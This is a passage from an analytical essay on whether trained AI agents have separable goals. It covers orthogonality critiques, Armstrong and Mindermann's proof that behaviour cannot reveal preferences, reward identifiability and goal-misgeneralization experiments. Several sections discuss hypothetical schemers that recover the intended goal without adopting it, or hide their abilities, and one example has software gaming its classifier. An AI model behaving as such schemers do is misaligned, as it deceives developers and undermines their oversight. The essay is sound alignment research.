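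The extra factor of $S$ makes intuitive sense. To be ready for every reward function, an agent has to know how likely each action is to lead to each of the $S$ states. For a single reward function, it only needs to know how good the results of each action are on average. The bounds support Millidge's claim that being ready for any goal is more demanding than being ready for a few, but they only measure how much experience an agent needs, not how it organizes what it has learned.

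### When one map is cheaper than many routes

Belrose and Pope's argument is weaker for an agent with many tasks. A device without a map could store which way to turn at each intersection to reach a given destination, but it would need 4,579 entries per destination, one for each of the other intersections.

| What the device has to do | Entries without a map | Entries in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Make one trip with 30 turns | 30 | 9,846 |
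| Reach one destination from anywhere | 4,579 | 9,846 |
| Reach ten destinations from anywhere | 45,790 | 9,846 |
| Reach any destination from anywhere | 20,971,820 | 9,846 |

By this count, the map is smaller once there are three destinations. In practice it would take more than three, because each map entry needs more memory than a single turn and the search program also needs memory. But with thousands of destinations, the map clearly takes less memory.

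Carlsmith similarly expects an AI that matches humans on diverse tasks to have a reusable ability to plan, as humans do. His reason is that people want AI systems that can do many things and cope with unexpected obstacles, and explicit planning suits this better than fixed habits. But he expects some habits to survive because they are fast. A bond trader with good instincts will often outperform one who reasons about every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market.

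Millidge's argument allows for this, since it treats full separation as one end of a trade-off. How far an AI moves towards that end depends on what it has to do and which resources are scarce. An AI may also need to be able to pursue far fewer than all possible goals. A reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that large models trained on broad data can pursue any goal that is plausible given those data, including most human goals.

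Structure in the environment can further reduce the experience a learner needs to prepare for any reward function. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studied environments in which a fixed list of features describes every situation and action, and both the rewards and the chances of each outcome are linear functions of those features. In these environments, preparing for any reward function is no harder than learning for a known one. Real environments are rarely this simple, but they are more structured than the worst cases in the other bounds.

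There is some experimental evidence that varied tasks lead networks to learn a reusable map. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The networks usually found the shortest route between two intersections. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' outputs, it looked little like Manhattan, and the networks often failed when forced to take detours. This suggested that the networks had learned to produce good routes without learning the map.

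*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined a network's internals and reached a different conclusion. The network accurately represented the intersections and the streets between them, and interventions on this internal map showed that the network used it to navigate. A map reconstructed from outputs can look wrong even if the internal map is right, because the network may make mistakes when using the internal map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that training also affected performance. Transformers that also learned to predict their own next internal state handled detours better than those trained in three other ways.

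These networks received a destination with every trip, so the experiments don't show that a network would develop a goal component if nobody gave it varied goals. Even a network that takes varied instructions may have a separate component only for its current task. Whatever makes it follow instructions could be spread across the network, and this is the kind of motivation that matters for scheming.

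### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, offers a different objection to separation in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Taylor argues that goals tend to change as an agent becomes more intelligent, but that intelligent agents don't all end up with the same goals. The name refers to a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Taylor thinks the relationship is somewhere between orthogonal, where the two are independent, and diagonal, where intelligence completely determines goals.

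Taylor's target is mainly a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Taylor takes this to imply that, for the length of an agent's code,

$$\text{length(agent)} \approx \text{length(intelligence)} + \text{length(goal)} + \text{constant}.$$

This would be wrong if some goals could reuse code that the agent already needs for thinking. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits to describe from scratch, but 150 bits using concepts in the planning code. In a count like Hubinger's, the 50 fewer bits would make programs with that goal $2^{50}$ times more common. A count of goals would then depend on the agent's capabilities. The reuse could favour the intended goal or an unintended one, depending on which concepts the agent has.

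Greater intelligence can also change the concepts in which an agent's goals are expressed. Human desires evolved long before anyone knew about atoms, and it isn't obvious how to restate them in terms of modern physics. An agent that wants paperclips might have a similar problem as its understanding of matter improves. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating goals from an old picture of the world into a new one. Reflection can change values more directly, as when people read moral philosophy and start to care about different things. Taylor adds that the human brain doesn't seem to keep beliefs in one part and unchanging values in another.

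Taylor also draws on *logical induction*, a method developed at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner can't yet prove or disprove. As the reasoner thinks for longer, its probabilities become more plausible. If its goals depend on those statements, its judgements about which outcomes are better also change. Taylor argues that nobody has shown how to attribute all these changes to beliefs while keeping the values fixed.

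These arguments are mostly conceptual, and Taylor accepts that someone might still find a clean way to separate beliefs from values. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, but admits it is unclear what this number would measure. One reader guessed 60 degrees and argued that arbitrarily intelligent agents should still be able to have any coherent goal that fits a realistic picture of the world. Taylor's argument threatens this weaker claim less, since it concerns which agents are possible rather than which ones training is likely to produce.

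*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further and argues that competition would work against narrow goals. An agent devoted to making paperclips would have to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its knowledge grew, and might lose to rivals that directly valued becoming more capable. The essay presents no experiments, and a reader objected that ants have been very successful without much intelligence. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason to expect goals that are good for humans.

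### Unsettled goals without a goal slot

Training can leave an agent's goal unsettled even if the agent has no separate goal component. For example, two devices might store a turn for each intersection but no map or destination. Both learn from a car that parks every morning by the café next to the station. After training, they store the same turns along the usual route but different turns elsewhere. If the station moves across town and roadworks force the car onto unfamiliar streets, one device might lead it to the new station and the other to the old café.

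Even if goal slots are as inefficient as Belrose and Pope believe, an agent could still pursue something its developers did not intend. Their argument does undermine the assumption that one can vary the goal and keep everything else the same. If an agent's goals and skills are tangled together, whatever redirects the goal may also damage the skills. For example, a device that only stores turns may well drive in circles on unfamiliar streets and reach neither the station nor the café.

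An agent that loses its capabilities in new situations is usually less dangerous than one that stays capable and pursues the wrong goal. The remaining worry is therefore about agents that stay capable in new situations without having a cleanly separate goal component. Carlsmith cites humans as evidence that such agents can exist, since people's motives are messy and some people still pursue power very effectively.

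## The view that behaviour cannot identify a goal

Suppose the station moves across town and a driver still goes to the café next to the old station. The driver may have wanted to reach the café, or may have been heading for the station with an out-of-date map. The two explanations predict the same journey because the difference in goals is offset by a difference in abilities. A situation that should distinguish between an agent's possible goals does so only for an observer who already knows something about the agent's competence.

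Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They were writing about humans, whose preferences an AI system might have to infer from their behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, so a system that took every action as a sign of what someone wants would often be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even knowing how a person would act in every situation doesn't determine what that person wants. Observing more situations may distinguish two goals that agree throughout training, but it can't resolve this ambiguity.

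### Policies, planners and reward functions

A *policy* $\pi$ gives the action that an agent takes in each situation. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number, here between −1 and 1, to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A *planner* $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A perfectly rational planner produces the policy that earns the most reward, while a short-sighted one produces a policy based only on the next step.

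A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and has to find the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

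### Someone who always takes the cake

Every afternoon a colleague offers someone a slice of cake, and they always take it. At least three kinds of agent would do this.

| Agent | Reward for taking the cake | Reward for leaving it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward |
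| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are |

Varying the offer doesn't reveal the goal. Suppose the person takes the cake when it is free but leaves it when it costs £10. The natural explanation is that they like cake, but not that much. But an anti-rational agent could hate cake and want to lose £10 even more than it wants to avoid the cake. It would then want to buy the cake, and so wouldn't buy it. The third agent takes cake out of habit, up to a certain price. Asking the person what they want only adds more behaviour to explain, since the anti-rational agent would also say "I love cake".

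The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. The cake-lover would welcome more cake, the cake-hater needs help to avoid it, and the creature of habit doesn't care. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, under some reward function it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose the helper can bring cake or not, and the person values one outcome at 1 and the other at −1. A helper that always brings cake may fall short by 2, the maximum. One that tosses a coin falls short by 1 on average, whichever outcome the person prefers, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average shortfall.

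### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

An anti-rational cake-hater sounds far-fetched, and a learner biased towards simple explanations might be expected to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They ask whether a preference for short programs would lead a learner to the planner and reward function that people consider reasonable.

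They argue that it would not, because three strange pairs are always close to the minimum length. These are general versions of the agents in the table:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$ combines a planner that always outputs $\pi$ with a reward of zero for everything.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$ combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other.
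- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ reverses both parts of the greedy pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. In each pair, one part contains practically all the information about the agent and the other contains almost none.

The degenerate pairs are short because each can be built from the shortest pair compatible with the policy. One extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns a program for that shortest pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these two conversions adds 50. Each degenerate pair then needs at most 1,000,100 bits. If the reasonable pair takes 1,010,000 bits, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit will consider each degenerate pair at least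 $2^{9{,}900}$ times more probable than the reasonable one.

Reversal causes a further problem, which affects every pair. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose a detailed theory describes a person as kind, forgetful and fond of cake. An equally accurate theory gives that person the opposite desires and a planner that reliably frustrates them. Armstrong points out, in an informal version of the argument, that the second theory needs only two extra minus signs. Even a small difference in length could matter to a learner that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, since 10 extra bits would make the reversed theory about 1,000 times less probable. But that advantage would depend on how the programming language happens to handle minus signs. In a language that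 described agents as minimizing a loss, the reversed theory might be the shorter one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs still do well if running time counts as well as length, provided planners can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each is trivial in at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still allow mixtures, such as an agent that acts from habit in half of all situations and greedily in the rest.

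### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they argue

The compatibility results are certain. Any reward function fits any policy under some planner, the three degenerate planner-reward pairs always fit, and reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add few bits. It follows almost immediately from this definition that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. The more substantial claim is that ordinary languages meet the definition. They plausibly do, since picking the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, but there is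 no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and say that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. One argument is that human irrationality is very detailed. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree about the rational choice in some well-known gambles, or change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have tried and failed for centuries to find a simple method for separating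 desires from mistakes.

These arguments make it likely that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture also requires that pair to be longer than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. This requirement might fail for a chess program that chooses its moves by searching ahead and scoring positions, because the shortest description of its moves may well consist of that search and that scoring rule. A degenerate pair would then have to contain both, plus some extra code, and would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. If human brains worked like this, simplicity might favour the reasonable pair, but only by a small margin, and the reversed pair would still be almost as simple.

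It is also unclear how far the argument applies to real machine learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced a repost of Armstrong's essay, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. The proof suggests, but doesn't establish, that the usual methods for keeping learned models simple would also fail.

The disentanglement theorem has a similar logic. Different sets of factors can produce the same pictures, just as different planners and reward functions can produce the same policy, so more of the same data doesn't help in either case. But rival factors have to keep all the information in the originals, while Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, so their first proof is trivial and a rival reward function can contain no information. The disentanglement theorem leaves open whether a preference for short programs would lead a learner to the right factors, whereas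 Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference would not lead it to a person's desires.

### When the observer knows the planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent is rational apart from random errors, which excludes the anti-rational cake-hater. A milder ambiguity remains, because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In an extreme example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal.

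Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a reward function that always fits a standard model of slightly noisy choice. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Like $R_\pi$, it only restates the behaviour as a desire to behave that way.

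A less obvious source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as the change

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The potential $\Phi$ can give any number to each state, except that it must be 0 wherever the process ends. Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and subtracts that of the state it leaves. Over a whole journey these changes cancel, apart from the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route.

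For example, someone at home can walk through a park to a bakery or go straight to a kiosk. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potential be 5 at home, 20 in the park and 0 at the bakery and the kiosk.

| Step or journey | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 |
| Park to bakery | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Home to kiosk | 8 | 8 + 0 − 5 = 3 |
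| Whole journey to the bakery | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4 |
| Whole journey to the kiosk | 8 | 3 |

The original rewards describe someone who likes the bakery. The shaped ones seem to describe someone who loves setting out for the park and dislikes arriving at the bakery. Both people go to the bakery, because under either set of rewards it earns them 1 more than going to the kiosk. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for a standard model of near-rational choice, behaviour in one known environment determines the reward function only up to potential shaping.

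Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues point out that it is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result. For example, Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, which improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent, according to Rawat and Rust. The system could recommend good routes without finding the one true description of what travellers want.

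Ambiguity can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose the park gate is locked, so that setting out for the park now ends the journey at the gate with no further reward. If rewards depend only on the action, the first person gets 0 for the park and 8 for the kiosk and goes to the kiosk, but the second gets 13 for the park and 3 for the kiosk and walks to the locked gate. If rewards also depend on where an action leads, the formula gives the second person −5 for arriving at the gate, and both people choose the kiosk.

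This kind of ambiguity has remedies. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, studied agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper proved that observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists work that instead observes several experts or varies how much the agent discounts the future. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions about a new policy.

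None of these remedies works if the planner is unknown. Observing someone in another environment reveals more of their policy, but the degenerate pairs fit the whole policy. In practice, the planner is never entirely known. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour without any errors. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, although people are usually more impatient over short delays. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which such errors led to large mistakes about rewards, and better models reduced those mistakes.

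### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so the problem can't be hopeless in everyday life. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, assumptions about desires or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

Some assumptions are easy to state. One reader of Armstrong's essay argued that if someone picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, we can surely rule out the theory that they wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that it takes very little information to exclude the few degenerate pairs in the essay, but that many other wrong reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Shah added that plausible assumptions can be false. For example, it seems safe to assume that people get what they want more often than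 if they acted at random, but they might be making the distant future worse without knowing it.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases give a learner a rough idea of how the two differ. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels, because it understands what they say about people's desires. In the pessimistic one, the examples aren't enough, and the learner treats those texts only as more behaviour to predict. Some biases may also be hard to tell from preferences. Armstrong considers anchoring, for example, formally very close to a matter of taste.

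A reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, someone may eat a whole cake and disapprove of having done so. The comparison could help to separate biases from preferences if biases affect actions and approval differently while preferences affect both equally, but that condition is itself a normative assumption.

This reply works only if someone can supply assumptions that are true and exclude nearly all the wrong pairs. Such assumptions may be harder to supply about AI systems than about people. Armstrong suggests that we understand other people partly by projecting our own preferences and beliefs onto them, and projection is a less reliable way to understand a trained network.

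### Knowledge of the agent's limits

A chess player who loses to a child may be weak or may be letting the child win. If we know the player is a grandmaster, the second explanation is better. Knowing what an agent can do rules out some possible planners, which makes its behaviour better evidence about its goal.

This knowledge has to come from somewhere else. We judge the grandmaster to be strong from games they presumably wanted to win, so we assumed a goal in order to measure the ability. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers deliberately assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, then inferred what the players believed about their serves. Inferring both the goal and the abilities from the same behaviour would bring back the original problem. Behaviour alone also only partly determines an agent's picture of the world, which is the subject of *The Limits of Predicting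 Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

Developers know a lot about an AI system's limits, such as how much memory it has and what information it receives. But a schemer might hide some of its abilities, so poor performance would not prove that it lacked them. Physical limits don't rule out the creature of habit either, because its planner $p_\pi$ can run exactly the same program as the cake-lover's brain and doesn't need a gigantic table of responses. Only the description of the program changes, with its calculations counted as habits and nothing counted as a desire.

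Another proposal is to assume that agents make the best use of limited time and computing power, so that many apparent mistakes become sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in theory provide information about human planners but would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it requires people to have roughly the same goals as evolution, which people don't.

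### Access to a network's weights

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who knows a policy but not the mechanism that produces it. Developers of an AI system can also examine its weights, which may contain evidence about its goals that its behaviour does not provide.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her with only one possible hand, which is unlikely. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the winning hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does have it. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

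Alice's algorithm could reveal her goal. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. An investigator could tell which version she uses by reading the code, provided that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A brain or a trained network has no such labels, so the investigator would first have to work out what its internal quantities represent.

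Even a full description of how some mechanisms work may not determine their goals. Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button. Whenever an outsider presses a switch, the machine changes to a second button, and the next press of the switch changes it back. That is its entire program. The machine might want to press the first button, with the switch overriding that desire, or it might want to press the second, with the switch freeing it to do so. It might also be perfectly rational, with the switch changing what it wants. Knowing the entire program gives us no reason to prefer any of these descriptions.

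Access to the weights could therefore identify a goal only if it revealed more structure than this machine has. A goal component would be enough if investigators could find it and change it. Suppose they could set the reward in all three cake-eaters to 1 for leaving the cake and 0 for taking it. The rational agent would leave the cake, while the anti-rational agent and the creature of habit would still take it. Raising the reward for taking it to 2 would then separate those two, because the anti-rational agent would leave the cake and the creature of habit would not. Observing their ordinary behaviour could not distinguish the three agents. But this method works only on an agent that has a goal component.

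## Does the theorem carry over from factors in data to goals in agents?

The impossibility theorem is about pictures and the factors that generate them. To apply it to an agent, we have to treat the agent's goal and its capabilities as two such factors, and something in training has to correspond to each of the theorem's premises. None of the works discussed so far checks whether this is the case. The comparison below, the delivery robot example and its calculations are therefore new arguments, not published results, though several experiments are relevant to them.

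| | Factors behind pictures | A goal in a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Generate the observations | Is a property of the learner |
| Variation | Vary independently of each other | The reward usually stays the same throughout |
| True value | Exists before learning starts | May not exist until training ends |
| Rival solutions | Any possible generative model | Networks that one training procedure tends to produce |

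### Four premises

A disc's position and brightness produce the picture a learner sees, so a code for the picture has to include brightness in some form, whether or not it mixes brightness with position. An agent, however, may contain nothing that corresponds to a goal. In reinforcement learning, the environment and the agent's own actions produce the observations, and the agent doesn't have to work out what determines its rewards. *Physics of RL*, which presents a simple mathematical model of such training, points out that an agent can earn high reward without representing reward at all. In the extreme case, it could store a table of good actions for every training environment.

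The match is closer when a network learns to imitate people. Writers' goals and skills both shape what they write, so goals are among the factors behind human text. But a network can represent the writers' goals without adopting any of them.

The second premise is that the factors vary independently. The theorem requires each factor to have a probability density, which a constant doesn't have. If every disc had the same brightness, a learner would need no number for brightness, and the question of whether it had mixed brightness with position wouldn't arise. A reward function that never changes during training is also a constant, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But the training data then contain no variation in goals from which a learner could learn a separate goal component.

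The things an agent might pursue are also not independent, since they often coincide in training. Träuble and colleagues showed that correlated factors can favour entanglement, but their proof requires a smooth, reversible way to convert these factors into independent ones. No such conversion exists if one factor completely determines the other.

The third premise is that there is a true value to recover. A disc has a position before any learner sees it, whereas training creates an agent's goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. They let each trained agent choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, so the training procedure alone didn't determine which object an agent would pursue.

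The developers' intended goal does exist before training, but an agent can recover it without adopting it, as a schemer does.

Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI has a true underlying goal even after training. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies aims at flies or at small black dots. The two usually coincide where frogs live, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor treated this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, that the frog's aim has no such precise content.

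Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's explicit internal objective need not be its goal. In their hypothetical example, hospital software generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software would exploit the classifier's mistakes, for example by telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. But they see no reason to expect the software to start blackmailing people to prevent lawsuits. So finding a component that looks like a goal may not be enough to predict behaviour, although a real AI's internal search could be much more sophisticated.

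The last premise concerns the range of possible solutions. The theorem allows arbitrary generative models, whereas gradient descent on a particular network favours some solutions over others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly. They proved that the networks that fit such data include separate subsets that rely only on colour and only on shape. Although the data did not determine which feature a network would use, three different types of network all followed colour almost perfectly on new combinations of the features, and ten random starting points gave similar results. They also found that solutions based on the preferred features took up far more of the parameter space.

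A strong bias isn't necessarily helpful, and it may change with the task. Shape mattered more than colour in a later experiment with maze agents, described below. Traits from earlier training can also affect what reinforcement learning strengthens. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with a simple model, including a "rich-get-richer" effect.

### The red door that was always the north door

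Suppose a robot learns to deliver parcels to a red door, which in training is always the north door. Its developers want it to go to the red one. Now take ten kinds of new situation in which the red door and the north door are different doors. Suppose the robot competently reaches one of them in each kind of situation, and always makes the same choice within a kind. It then has

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

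possible patterns of behaviour, all equally capable. In only two of these does it pursue a single target throughout, either the red door or the north door. In the others it might, for example, go to the red door indoors and the north door outdoors, or follow no obvious rule.

If training is equally likely to produce each of these patterns, the chance that the robot has a single target is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 per cent. But if the robot has a goal component that contains either "red door" or "north door", each with a probability of one half, it is certain to have a single target.

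The claim that training produces capable agents but doesn't favor any particular goal usually assumes something like the goal component. That assumption excludes 1,022 of 1,024 equally capable patterns, so the claim relies on a bias even though it sounds like a claim that there is none. How much the assumption excludes is easier to see if we also allow the robot to reach neither door.

| Requirement | Patterns that meet it | Share of the previous row |
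|---|---|---|
| None: red door, north door or neither | 59,049 | |
| Reaches a door in every kind of situation | 1,024 | 1 in 58 |
| Always pursues the same target | 2 | 1 in 512 |
| Always pursues the red door | 1 | 1 in 2 |

A bias towards capability reduces the 59,049 patterns to 1,024. A further bias, towards having one target in all situations, reduces those to two. The choice between red and north arises only at this point, and it is the smallest step in the table. The sizes of the first two steps depend on how finely one divides up the situations. With 20 kinds of situation, only 2 of the 1,048,576 capable patterns have a single target, but the last step is still a choice between two patterns.

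The result also depends on what a goal component can contain. If it could hold "the red door indoors and the north door outdoors", and likewise instructions for every other pattern of behaviour, treating all its possible contents as equally likely would give the same answer as treating all behaviours as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares the choice of what to count to the choice of a map projection. A Mercator map, for example, makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

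One reader defended the counting argument against Belrose and Pope by imagining a program that ends with the words "the goal is" and treats whatever random bits come next in memory as its goal. This clearly illustrates indifference over the content of the goal. But the rest of the program is far from random, because it already has a place for a goal and can pursue whatever goal is stored there.

What one assumes about the robot's structure also affects what one can learn from testing it. Suppose it chooses the red door in the first nine kinds of situation. If all 1,024 patterns were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will choose red in the tenth is still one half. If it has a goal component with one of the two targets, the very first choice revealed all the others. Even a weak expectation of a single target makes a difference. Someone might start with a probability of 1 per cent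 that the robot has one, and spread the other 99 per cent evenly over all 1,024 patterns. After nine red doors, the probability that the robot has a single target rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times \frac{1}{2}}{0.01 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{512}} \approx 72\%.$$

We have some reason to expect a capable robot to keep the same target throughout a long journey, because if it switched targets halfway down a corridor, it might reach neither door. But it doesn't need to keep that target in the next building. Scheming requires a more lasting target, because a schemer has to keep pursuing the same end during training and long afterwards.

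Carlsmith openly assumes that the models he discusses will act competently in new situations, in ways their goals predict. He contrasts this with describing a model as a tangle of cognition that gets high reward in training, without predicting that its behaviour elsewhere will serve a consistent goal. If the whole discussion of alignment is substantially misguided, he thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely reasons.

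### Whether real learners choose consistently

Experiments can test whether trained networks behave more like the two single-target patterns or the other 1,022. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then another. No training maze contained two objects, so training never constrained how an agent should choose between them. Brown and Young then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

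There are 276 such pairs, so there are $2^{276}$, or about $10^{83}$, ways to prefer one object in each pair. Only 24!, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$, of these correspond to a consistent ranking of the objects. If agents chose according to a random pattern, their choices on some pairs would not help to predict the rest. But when Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted, for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often.

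This is evidence against indifference over behaviour, at least for these agents, but not evidence for a goal component. An agent that heads for whatever most strongly activates its detectors for crosses and for red would also choose fairly consistently. Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices quite well from scores for separate features such as colour and shape. Shape had more influence than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so the experiment can't show how much an individual agent's preferences depend on chance.

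*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied a choice between two grammar rules, which is closer to the choice between red and north. Networks learned to turn statements into questions, and in training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct rule moves the main auxiliary, "does", and the simpler rule moves the first, "doesn't". Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds on each of several mixtures of data, and all of them perfectly handled the kind of sentence on which the rules agree.

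The stable runs ended with a score of either 100 per cent or 0 per cent on the sentences that distinguish the rules, so each had settled on one rule. Other runs kept shifting between the rules while still performing perfectly on familiar sentences. The networks also learned to copy statements. When those statements had at least 50 different grammatical structures, training reliably settled on a rule. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with fewer than five, the networks memorised the structures instead of learning a general rule.

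The result suggests that a learner's bias towards consistency can depend on its training data, although rules of grammar are not goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found exceptions among maze agents too. When they offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, several agents reached an object efficiently but had no preference for either. These agents were capable but had no single target, at least for that choice.

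### What each view may infer

People who think training leaves the goal open can cite the theorem as a precedent for arguing that a high score doesn't prove an agent has the intended goal. But the theorem doesn't justify assuming that the agent has a goal component, or treating capabilities differently from goals. The robot's training data don't guarantee that it will reach any door in a new building, let alone the right one. If inductive biases explain why it reaches one, they might also affect which door it chooses.

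People who think a goal component needs its own explanation can cite the theorem to argue that we shouldn't assume a clean split between goals and capabilities, but not as evidence that such a split is improbable. The theorem also doesn't imply that a robot without a goal component would have no definite target.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't identify a goal doesn't depend on the theorem. Anyone who cites the theorem in support of their argument should also mention later results showing that factors in data can be identified with the help of auxiliary variables or pairs of images. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out identifying goals by other means, such as examining the network's weights.

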